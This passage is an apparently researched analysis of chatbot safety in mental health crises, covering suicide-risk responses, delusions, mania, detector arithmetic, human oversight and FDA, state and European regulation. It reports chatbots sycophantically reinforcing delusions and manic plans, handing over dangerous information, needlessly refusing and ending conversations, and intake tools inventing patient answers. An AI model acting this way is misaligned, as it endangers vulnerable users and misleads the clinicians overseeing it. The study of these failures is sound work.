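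Psychiatrists are accountable for their decisions from their first day in the job. A psychiatrist who harms Dennis through carelessness may have to explain it to him, a court or a licensing body, and may lose the right to practise. Accountability gives the psychiatrist a reason to check a diagnosis and gives Dennis somewhere to complain, but it does not make the diagnosis correct. A company could accept responsibility for its chatbot's advice, but more training data would not create that responsibility.

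Doctors who use language models usually see the final decision as theirs. Most of the German trainee GPs interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* took this view, and one said, "I need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Yet three admitted that a model's answer had come close to strongly influencing them in a real case. A doctor can be fully responsible for a decision and still have let the model make it. If a psychiatrist approves a chatbot's plan for Dennis after a ten-second look, Dennis has someone to hold responsible, but the advice is no safer.

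## Responses to suicide risk, delusions and mania

A chatbot that fails to ask Dennis, the bus driver, about his concentration leaves a gap in his history, but one that overlooks a plan for suicide could cost him his life. A safe response takes four steps, and a chatbot can fail at any one of them while managing the others:

1. Notice the risk. Dennis might write that his family would manage better without him, which is easy to mistake for ordinary gloom.
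2. Ask about it. The chatbot has to ask directly whether he is thinking of suicide, whether he has a plan and whether he intends to act on it.
3. Judge how urgent it is. A passing wish not to wake up may call for an appointment this week, while a plan for tonight calls for emergency help.
4. Connect him to help. He needs to know whom to contact now, and the reply should make it likely that he will.

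Few tests cover the second step, because researchers usually write the person's messages in advance, and a scripted person can't answer a question.

### ChatGPT Health's crisis message

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported about 40 million daily users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety test, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 replies in total. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether someone played down the symptoms. Three doctors used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to set the correct level of urgency.

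Dennstädt reports in *ChatGPT Health* that the tool judged 51.6% of emergencies less urgent than they were and was too cautious about nearly 65% of harmless complaints. It agreed with the doctors on 93% of the cases in between. These figures combine all specialties, so they don't show whether the tool was worse at psychiatry.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a link to crisis lines when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared reliably when the thoughts were vague and passive, but usually did not when a patient described a specific plan and also supplied normal laboratory results. The senior investigator, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, physician Kenny Lin quotes the investigators' warning that users cannot predict when the banner will appear.

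In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article for an app company, Moen (2026) reports that a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 cases of suicidal thinking. Moen does not name the product in the summary, but the description fits ChatGPT Health. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the display rate runs from about 12% to 55%, so the result is better evidence that the banner appears inconsistently than of how often it fails to appear.

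The laboratory results may have been a distraction. In these cases the replies were mainly about the physical findings, and patients were told that their normal results did not point to a medical cause for the thoughts. Someone like Dennis could easily create the same situation if his psychiatrist orders blood tests to rule out a physical illness and he uploads the results with a message about how he feels.

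In borderline medical cases, the tool was also more likely to make a less urgent recommendation after a remark that friends were not worried. The remark multiplied the odds by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. If the same happens in psychiatric cases, Dennis could get less urgent advice if he mentions that his brother thinks he only needs a holiday.

In some cases outside psychiatry, the tool also identified a danger but did not advise acting on it. In one asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised the patient to wait. The test covers the tool at one point in time, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

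### Recognition without referral

Nix (TIME, October 2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 25 models in *DistressBench*. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted a separate rubric for each conversation, and a clinician revised it. Three models decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion, and scores are percentages of the total weight of the criteria.

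| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the person to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best at avoiding harm and worst on criteria that required them to do something. The least worrying low score is the one for disclaimers, because the prompt used to draft the rubrics called for a disclaimer criterion in every rubric.

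Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinician had specified for directing the person to help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 77% still named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the final reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5% the whole conversation offered none. If the sample is typical, about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis offered no such route (5.5% of 35.3%). More often, the advice was incomplete or too general. A model might give Dennis a crisis number but not suggest that he call his brother and ask him to come over.

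The headline finding may also overstate how well the models recognise distress. The published counts imply that the models met every recognition criterion in about 68% of scored conversations, and every criterion for both recognition and directing the person to help in about 44%. But clinicians agreed less about recognition than about anything else on the rubric. Some expected a reply to name the distress, while others accepted one that showed understanding without naming it.

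Almost all chatbots fail when held to strict standards. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* concludes that none of six major models met basic clinical safety standards for high-risk situations, and Moen cites a test in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response. In *DistressBench*, the median model met every criterion in 2.3% of conversations but scored 71.4% of the available weight. Example answers written by the clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote, so this isn't a fair measure of how a clinician would perform.

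Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. Its typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too large, because a safety plan takes up space, but a person in crisis may not read 747 words.

Models often seemed able to meet the criteria they had missed. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own reply beside one that met a missed criterion. For 85% of the rubric weight lost, the model could tell which reply met the criterion when told what it was, but did not consider that reply better. Better knowledge alone would not fix this. Developers would need to decide whose standard a reply should meet, and clinicians would need to confirm that the rubric sets the right one.

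One model had a separate problem with its safety filter. The model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Like the banner in ChatGPT Health, the filter responded to the wrong signal. A test that counts only harmful replies would count these empty responses as safe.

### Asking about suicide

The user's messages in *DistressBench* are fixed. Dennis's next message is the same whether or not the model asks if he has a plan. The test of ChatGPT Health used cases that already included the important facts. Both tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would discover a plan that someone had not mentioned.

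Interviews with simulated patients are more informative. For instance, the interviewer that Schmidgall and colleagues trained still under-triaged some patients who concealed the danger. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes similar results from clinician-led tests of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk appeared subtly or developed over a long conversation.

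Clinicians also predict suicide poorly, so no one should expect a chatbot to tell from Dennis's answers whether he will attempt it. His answers can still show what help he needs tonight, such as someone to stay with him.

### Stigma and inappropriate replies

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten prompts to test models, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each prompt had a yes-or-no test of whether the reply was appropriate. GPT-4o and three Llama 3.1 models each replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. This is one of the few studies in this area to directly measure the gap between models and clinicians.

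The models responded well to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. One suicide prompt combined a recent loss with a request for information that could be dangerous to someone at risk. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, then supplied the information.

The models handled delusions worst. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately only about 45% of the time. In one prompt, the user claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was acting normally. Every model asked to hear more, but none told the user that they were alive. A psychiatrist might also begin by asking for more, and a test of one reply can't show whether a model would have corrected the user later. Across all ten prompts, five commercial therapy chatbots did worse than the models, replying appropriately about 50% of the time. One of the chatbots referred to the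 user's feelings "after passing away".

The study used two prompts per symptom, so a single awkward prompt can change a score a lot. The researchers did try to help the models respond well, for example by giving them instructions based on clinical guidelines and, in some runs, long extracts from real therapy sessions.

In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues asked models about fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. The questions included whether the model would work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time overall and 43% for alcohol dependence. The largest Llama model gave them 75% of the time overall and 79% for alcohol dependence. Neither model gave stigmatising answers about people with ordinary troubles.

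This could matter for Dennis, who drinks and may be ashamed of it. But a language model has no neighbours or colleagues, and Moore et al. accept that such answers may not predict how the model treats a user. A better test would give a model two otherwise identical requests for help, one from a heavy drinker, and compare the advice.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old models. A study of whole conversations with nine later or comparable models gives a better idea of whether newer ones have improved and how a problem can grow from one reply to the next.

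### How a conversation can strengthen a belief

A language model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it accepts a false belief early on, that acceptance becomes part of the material for everything it writes afterwards. Suppose Dennis is in a manic episode:

1. He writes that he is sleeping three hours a night, has never felt better and wants to start his own bus company.
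2. The chatbot congratulates him on his energy and asks which routes he has in mind.
3. Encouraged, he stays up planning routes and returns with a scheme to borrow against his house.
4. The conversation now contains several messages that treat the company as a good idea. A comparison of loans fits them better than a question about his sleep.

Each reply would be reasonable if Dennis were well. A psychiatrist would be more likely to go back to the three hours' sleep or ask to speak to his brother.

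A chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who believes the neighbours are watching. The chatbot agrees that this sounds frightening and plausible, the user feels understood and offers a more elaborate account, and further agreement strengthens the belief. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), reassurance creates a similar loop. A user asks whether something is contaminated, the chatbot says it is safe, and the brief relief makes the user more likely to ask again.

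Sycophancy makes such loops more likely, but ordinary warmth can start one too. The danger also depends on how the user expresses the belief. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests by Yeung and colleagues in which models were more likely to reinforce simulated users' delusions when the users expressed them subtly than when they stated them outright. A model that would question a claim to be the king of England might therefore not question Dennis's bus company.

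### The 810-conversation study

The journal version of the loops paper, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), measured how often simulated conversations went wrong and when. The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six intentions, such as seeking confirmation of a belief or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the chatbot's behaviour over the whole conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it turn by turn, both on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

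Scores were worst for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and best for OCD. They rose as conversations went on, fastest in psychosis and mania. Conversations with a simulated user who had no psychiatric vulnerability scored significantly better.

The result for mania is almost the reverse of what Moore and colleagues found, although both studies included GPT-4o. The studies used different scoring, and the length of the exchange probably matters too. A single message full of manic plans is easy to recognise, but when a plan grows over eight turns, a model has many chances to help with the next small step.

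Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02. GPT-5 was second at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst average. Because Claude models also played the user and did the scoring, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, which was still better than any other model's original score.

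Some of the rise over time may come from the simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to provoke failures. To test this, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more on the ten-point scale. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply improved sharply. In another experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Later replies improved for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on average, so a persistent user can still draw the chatbot back into bad replies.

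The scoring is less certain than the number of ratings suggests. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.49. Ratings of the same exchange by two clinicians correlated at only 0.41, so even experts often disagreed about how concerning a reply was. The clinicians did find the simulated users believable and considered only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial.

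Ten turns is also short compared with months of nightly conversation. Rein and colleagues collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fail. They recorded violations in 18, including reinforcement of psychosis in 10 and sycophancy in 15. Long conversations can therefore defeat a lightweight model's safeguards, but we can't tell from 20 deliberate attempts how often this happens to ordinary users. The University of Oxford gives the same warning about the 810 conversations, which were also stress tests.

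### How often harm occurs

Nobody knows how often chatbots harm people with mental health problems. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, by Alexander Diel and colleagues, includes 119 papers and lists 22 types of risk and harm, from sycophancy to the sudden shutdown of a chatbot someone depends on. The list comes from the 32 papers that contain arguments rather than data, so its entries are concerns, and the reviewers consider it unclear how often most of them occur or how badly they affect people.

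Of the review's 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages. Such tests can show that a model gives bad advice, but not whether a user would follow it. Only seven papers dealt mainly with psychosis, and six of those were theoretical. The reviewers looked only for harm, so the review can't show whether harm outweighs benefit.

Developers have better data than outside researchers. According to the review, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate does not show how many became distressed because of ChatGPT. Many would have been unwell anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

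The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. It comes from OpenAI's automated classifiers, which nobody outside the company has verified. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the 0.15%. They could also have missed people who hinted at suicide without mentioning it.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with safeguards meant to stop harmful conversations from escalating. Diel and colleagues note that early independent analyses still found risks. Newer models scored better in the 810-conversation study, which supports the general claim of progress, but the study did not test that update. Its researchers also accessed the models directly, without the filters, memory and other features of the consumer products.

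NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. The people who might have stepped in did not know about these thoughts. Her case shows the risk in people's willingness to confide in a chatbot, which is also one of the main arguments for using one.

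Several families have also filed lawsuits alleging that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, and media reports describe delusions that began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. Chat records can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish that a person would have lived if the chatbot had written something else. An allegation that a court has not yet decided is even weaker evidence.

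Cases like these are good evidence that serious harm is possible, but they don't show how often it happens. Reporters and lawyers hear about deaths, but there is no public record when someone stops chatting and calls a friend. Reports of benefit are no easier to verify. In a survey that Moore and colleagues cite, some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, credited it with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

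To measure the rate, researchers would need to follow a large group of users and a comparable group of non-users, with access to the conversations and later health records. Even a study of 10,000 people might include too few suicides to detect a difference, so researchers would probably have to count emergency visits or suicide attempts as well.

### Needless alarm and refusal

A chatbot can also overreact. Suppose Dennis mentions that he sometimes hopes not to wake up. He has no plan to kill himself and has an appointment next week, but the chatbot tells him to go to an emergency department and refuses to continue. He may spend a night in a waiting room, or decide never to mention the subject again. Rein and colleagues cite research in which poorly judged refusals discouraged people from seeking help.

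False alarms are hard to avoid because most people who express despair are not in immediate danger. If 1,000 users describe feeling hopeless and 20 are at immediate risk, a filter that catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 18 people correctly and 98 needlessly. The 98 lose very little if the filter only adds a crisis number while the conversation continues, but ending the conversation would deprive all 116 people of whatever support they were getting, including the 18 at immediate risk.

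Current tests measure missed crises much better than overreaction. Every conversation in *DistressBench* concerns suicide or self-harm, and its rubrics have no negative weights, so a model that gave everyone the same long list of crisis services would lose few points. ChatGPT Health's excessive caution about harmless complaints shows why that is a problem. Making every reply more urgent would reduce missed emergencies but increase overreaction.

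A fairer test would include people who are sad, grieving or joking, as well as people who have had passive suicidal thoughts for years and already have a doctor. Clinicians would judge whether each reply was too strong or too weak, and the test would report the two errors separately. It should also let the conversation continue, because a chatbot that asks Dennis one more question may find out that he needs help tonight or can safely wait for his appointment.

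## Safeguards and limits for deployment

The right safeguards depend on who sees a model's output and who can act on it. If a public chatbot suggests an antidepressant to Dennis, the bus driver, without asking about periods of high energy, he may go straight to his doctor and request one. If the same model interviews him before an appointment, a psychiatrist can still ask the question it missed.

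### Four uses

| Use | Who sees the output | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The user | The user; the company can add warnings or end the conversation |
| Product sold for mental health | The user, and sometimes the seller's staff | The user, the staff, and a prescriber if there is one |
| Intake tool | A clinician, before treatment starts | The clinician |
| Aid that only clinicians consult | A clinician | The clinician |

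With a public chatbot, the failures that matter most are incomplete referrals in a crisis and gradual agreement with a delusion or a manic plan. The company usually can't keep out people with psychosis, because it doesn't know who they are. Safety checks therefore need to cover the whole conversation, since a single message, such as one about bus routes, can look harmless on its own. When the risk is unclear, the chatbot should ask directly about suicide, and crisis contacts should stay on the screen whatever else the user uploads. Outsiders also need to be able to test the chatbot. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, that developers of mental health tools should provide an interface through which independent researchers could simulate crises, according to the agency's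 *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

A company that sells a mental health product can choose its users and pay staff to respond to emergencies. It needs to do both, because commercial therapy chatbots did worse than general models in tests by Moore and colleagues. Sellers often exclude people at high risk. MedTech Dive reports, for example, that SonderMind's app for anxiety and depression is not meant for people with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes, psychosis or PTSD. But a form asking about past mania would not exclude Dennis, because he remembers only a good fortnight. A clinician's assessment before he starts and an agreed plan for what happens if he gets worse would be a better safeguard.

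An intake tool can omit a question or record an answer the patient never gave. Schmidgall and colleagues looked for invented details in the interviews where psychiatrists played the patients, including symptoms that the summary recorded as present or absent although nobody had discussed them. These appeared in 5 of 60 encounters before training and 1 of 60 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. A false "no history of mania" is worse than a blank because it discourages the psychiatrist from asking. The researchers propose a checklist that keeps the interview open until the tool has covered every mandatory topic, and a separate monitor that looks for warning signs the tool has not followed up. The summary should also mark topics as "not asked" and link each statement to the patient's own words. If Dennis discloses a suicide plan on Friday evening and his appointment is on Monday,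 the tool needs its own route to emergency help.

When only clinicians consult the model, the main dangers are too many diagnoses and wrong advice that sounds convincing. Patients never see the output, but they can still be harmed if their doctor believes it. One safeguard is for the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The model's diagnosis should come with the evidence against it and a list of missing facts. Schmidgall and colleagues note that a software filter can also block some harmful drug recommendations, because the drug's name appears in the output.

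### What a reviewer can miss

Many proposals rely on a "human in the loop", a clinician who reviews the model's work. Suppose an intake tool sends a psychiatrist an accurate summary of a patient's answers, reporting three months of low mood, poor sleep, and passive thoughts of death with no plan. The summary would not show that the tool failed to ask about high energy. A psychiatrist who had conducted the interview would know which questions had come up. The full transcript would help only if the reviewer checked it for omissions, which is harder than checking what it contains.

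A fluent summary may also make the reviewer less inclined to check it. No study appears to have measured how often psychiatrists defer to a flawed AI intake summary, but physicians in other fields often abandoned correct answers when a model cited a source for a wrong one. Choosing senior reviewers may not solve this, because years in practice are only weakly linked to accuracy. At the FDA meeting, committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders cannot overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what the systems are allowed to do. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts.

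Reviewers' time is also limited, and companies have a financial reason to use less of it. Limbic, a London company, offers 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone with an AI voice agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review patients' progress and the content of sessions, receive real-time safety alerts, and can take over. Chief executive Ross Harper says the company can support far more patients because it depends less on the supply of clinicians. That is a benefit, but each patient gets less of a clinician's time. In a hypothetical case, a clinician overseeing 200 patients with weekly sessions would have about 67 hours of recordings a week, and would have to rely on summaries and alerts for most of them.

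A committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors to step in when a conversation raises concerns, replied that regulations must require enough counsellors for the number of users. As a further safeguard, clinicians could interview a random sample of patients again without first reading the tool's summary. This would reveal questions the tool had failed to ask, which even a careful reading of the summary cannot do reliably.

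### A risk detector at scale

If clinicians can't read every conversation, software has to select which ones they see. This example assumes that 1,000 of 1 million conversations involve acute risk, and that a detector misses 12.9% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 12.9% is the rate at which Schmidgall and colleagues' trained model under-triaged simulated patients designed to make it fail, so it is not a measured miss rate for any detector.

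| | Acute risk | No acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 871 | 9,990 | 10,861 |
| Not flagged | 129 | 989,010 | 989,139 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If each conversation comes from a different person, the detector finds 871 people, misses 129 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 8% of its flags are correct (871 of 10,861). At five minutes per flag, clinicians would need about 905 hours to review them all, including about 830 hours on false alarms. To find the 129 missed people by reading unflagged conversations at random, clinicians would have to read about 7,700 for each person found.

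Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption changed | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 871 | 129 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Detector misses 5% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% | 871 | 129 | 999 | 47% |
| Acute risk is ten times as common | 8,710 | 1,290 | 9,900 | 47% |

A detector that misses fewer people could save lives, but it would barely reduce the reviewers' workload per correct flag. In the last row, which might describe a service for people who are already ill, the detector's flags are more often correct, but it misses ten times as many people.

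A chatbot could reduce the false alarms by asking every flagged user directly about suicide and referring only those who give worrying answers to a clinician. If this step kept 90% of the flagged users at risk and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 44% of the remaining flags would be correct. The number of at-risk people missed would rise from 129 to 216, because some would deny their suicidal thoughts.

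### The FDA since November 2025

An FDA advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss devices that use generative AI to diagnose or treat mental health conditions. The meeting did not cover general chatbots. The members considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot for depression and four ways of using it in adults, each more independent than the last. Their advice does not bind the FDA.

| Proposed use in adults | Committee's view |
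|---|---|
| On prescription, for people with diagnosed depression who are not in therapy | Could widen access; evaluation should begin with clinician oversight |
| Without prescription, for people with diagnosed depression | Only for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Without a clinician, to diagnose and treat depression | Much riskier, because current AI cannot reliably rule out other conditions or detect suicidality |
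| Without a clinician, to diagnose and treat several conditions involving sadness | Riskiest of all |

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records agreement that, even for the prescription version, a clinician should first assess the patient, including for medical causes. Committee members considered use by children and adolescents riskier still.

At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The law firm Steptoe reported in July 2026 that there were still none, although the FDA had cleared a diabetes app with a language model that talks to patients. In that app, a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan set by the patient's doctor, and the model handles only the conversation. This separation would be harder to achieve in psychiatry, because there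 is no formula for deriving a diagnosis from Dennis's answers.

Some unauthorised products can reach patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that the agency may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for devices that support clinician-supervised outpatient care. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. Manufacturers must collect data on how their devices perform, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. In August 2026, Limbic and SonderMind became the first two behavioural health companies in the pilot. Their participation is not evidence that the FDA has found their products safe and effective.

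The FDA also released a discussion paper that month. Its page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that, under the approach discussed, the FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious its errors could be. A device would first take standard tests, then go through a clinical check, which might involve standardised patients or a study of real ones. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to make that trade.

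The comment period closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. The FDA's paper is meant to inform future guidance, so for now it does not change companies' obligations.

### State laws

American states have moved faster, mostly by using their power to license therapists. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic communication with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The legality of an AI intake interview might depend on whether it counts as therapeutic communication.

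Nevada passed a similar law in June 2025 that also targets companies' claims about what their systems can do (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025). According to Newsday, Utah permits therapy chatbots but requires them to protect users' health information and disclose that they are AI. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states with new restrictions. Colorado's law, in effect since 12 August, prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how licensed therapists use AI. Maine allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026).

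Other rules apply to the AI tools clinicians use. Holland & Knight (2026) describe state laws that restrict autonomous clinical decisions by AI, require clinicians to tell patients when they use it, and sometimes require consent. Disclosure and consent address the risk that a patient never learns of a model's role, but they don't make a missed question less likely.

New York and California require companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The laws cover some products that don't claim to offer therapy, but naming a crisis line is only part of a good response. Neither law sets a maximum rate of missed crises, so a company could have a protocol that rarely activates when it should.

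Lopopolo (2026) points out in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* that the same product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal liability in another. A ban on AI therapy may also do little about the most common products, general chatbots, because people who can't buy a therapy app can still describe their symptoms to a chatbot.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs such decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. From August 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will add duties for these products, such as designing the system so that people can oversee it and recognise when they are relying on it too much.

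British device law also depends on a product's intended purpose. A Limbic product was the first mental health AI to gain class IIa certification in Britain, according to Fierce Healthcare. In both places, a general chatbot whose maker does not present it as a medical device will usually fall outside these rules, even if many people ask it about depression. Intended purpose is a workable legal test but a poor measure of risk, because Dennis may follow the same advice whether it comes from a regulated device or a general chatbot.

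### Professional bodies and the case against strict limits

Mental health professionals mostly want tighter rules. At the FDA meeting, Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment, and called for human oversight and restricted access for high-risk uses. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for stronger evidence before and after release, and for a public list of authorised products so people can tell them from untested ones. The Irish professional bodies want a ban on AI therapy.

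*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists that the British Psychological Society published in October 2026. About 70% were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. Respondents worried about the lack of clinical oversight (88%), inaccurate information (87%) and overreliance (80%), and 76% said AI was harming clients' wellbeing. They also reported that the number of patients using AI for support had risen 49% over the past year.

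These practitioners may have heard clients describe harm, so their concerns deserve attention. But they don't meet people who felt better after using a chatbot and never sought therapy, and the practitioners most worried about AI may have been the most likely to respond. The survey is good evidence of what some professionals think, but we can't rely on it to estimate how often chatbots harm people.

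The main objection to strict limits is that they can leave people with no help at all. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team developed Therabot, warned the FDA's committee against rigid rules that would allow such tools only on prescription or for a single diagnosis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, said in an Associated Press report republished by Newsday that millions already use these tools and "they're not going back".

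All three stand to benefit from lighter rules, but their argument still has merit. A prescription requirement excludes people who can't get an appointment, and they may turn to a general chatbot with fewer safeguards. How much they would lose by doing so is unclear, since the specialised app in Kuta and colleagues' trial did no better than ChatGPT. The committee raised a different concern, that wider access could deepen inequality if chatbots become the standard treatment for people in underserved areas while others see clinicians.

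A reasonable compromise would be to regulate a product by what it does, whatever its maker calls it. An app that helps people keep a sleep diary needs little supervision, but one that diagnoses them or advises them to change their medicine should have far more.

### Evidence needed before supervision ends

A supervised trial tests the product and its supervisors together. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, and an unsupervised user would not have had that help. Before removing clinicians, a company should therefore count each necessary intervention as a failure of the unsupervised product.

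The FDA's committee suggested that an autonomous device may need to perform as well as one with human involvement. A small trial that finds no significant difference between the two would not show that they perform equally well, because it could easily miss a large difference. Investigators should decide in advance how much worse the autonomous version may perform, and then recruit enough people to rule out a larger difference than that.

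Rare emergencies make this difficult. If a product misses a share *m* of crises, independently of one another, the chance that it handles *n* of them without a miss is:

chance of no misses = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

A product that misses 1% of crises has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. A product would therefore need to catch about 300 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 involves acute risk, a trial would need about 300,000 conversations to include that many crises. Clinicians would also have to identify the crises without relying on the product's detector, because the crises it missed would otherwise go uncounted.

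One method in the FDA's discussion paper is shadow deployment, in which a product makes decisions that nobody acts on while clinicians treat patients as usual. This can show whether the product would have judged Dennis's risk correctly from a psychiatrist's interview, but not whether it would have asked the right questions. To test that, the product and a clinician should also interview the same patients separately, with some patients seeing the product first and others the clinician.

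The trial should include the people who will use the product. The committee wanted long trials run by independent investigators, with few exclusions, better comparisons than waiting lists, and measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms. Psychiatric trials should also report missed emergencies, needless alarms, wrong diagnoses, harmful changes to medicines and delays in seeking other care. If a trial excludes people with a history of mania, the company must show that it can also identify and exclude them in ordinary use, including those who, like Dennis, don't know they have that history.

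Approval for one use should not extend to others. A product might be approved to guide people with diagnosed mild depression through exercises without supervision, but still need a clinician for diagnosis and medication. Approval should apply only to the version tested, since some newer models scored lower than their predecessors on HealthBench's psychiatric conversations. After each major update, the company should repeat the safety tests and restore supervision if the results get worse.

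Monitoring after release should continue even when the software stays the same, and it has to go beyond the product's own records. A user who stops writing may have recovered or be in hospital, and the company won't know which without follow-up calls or health records.
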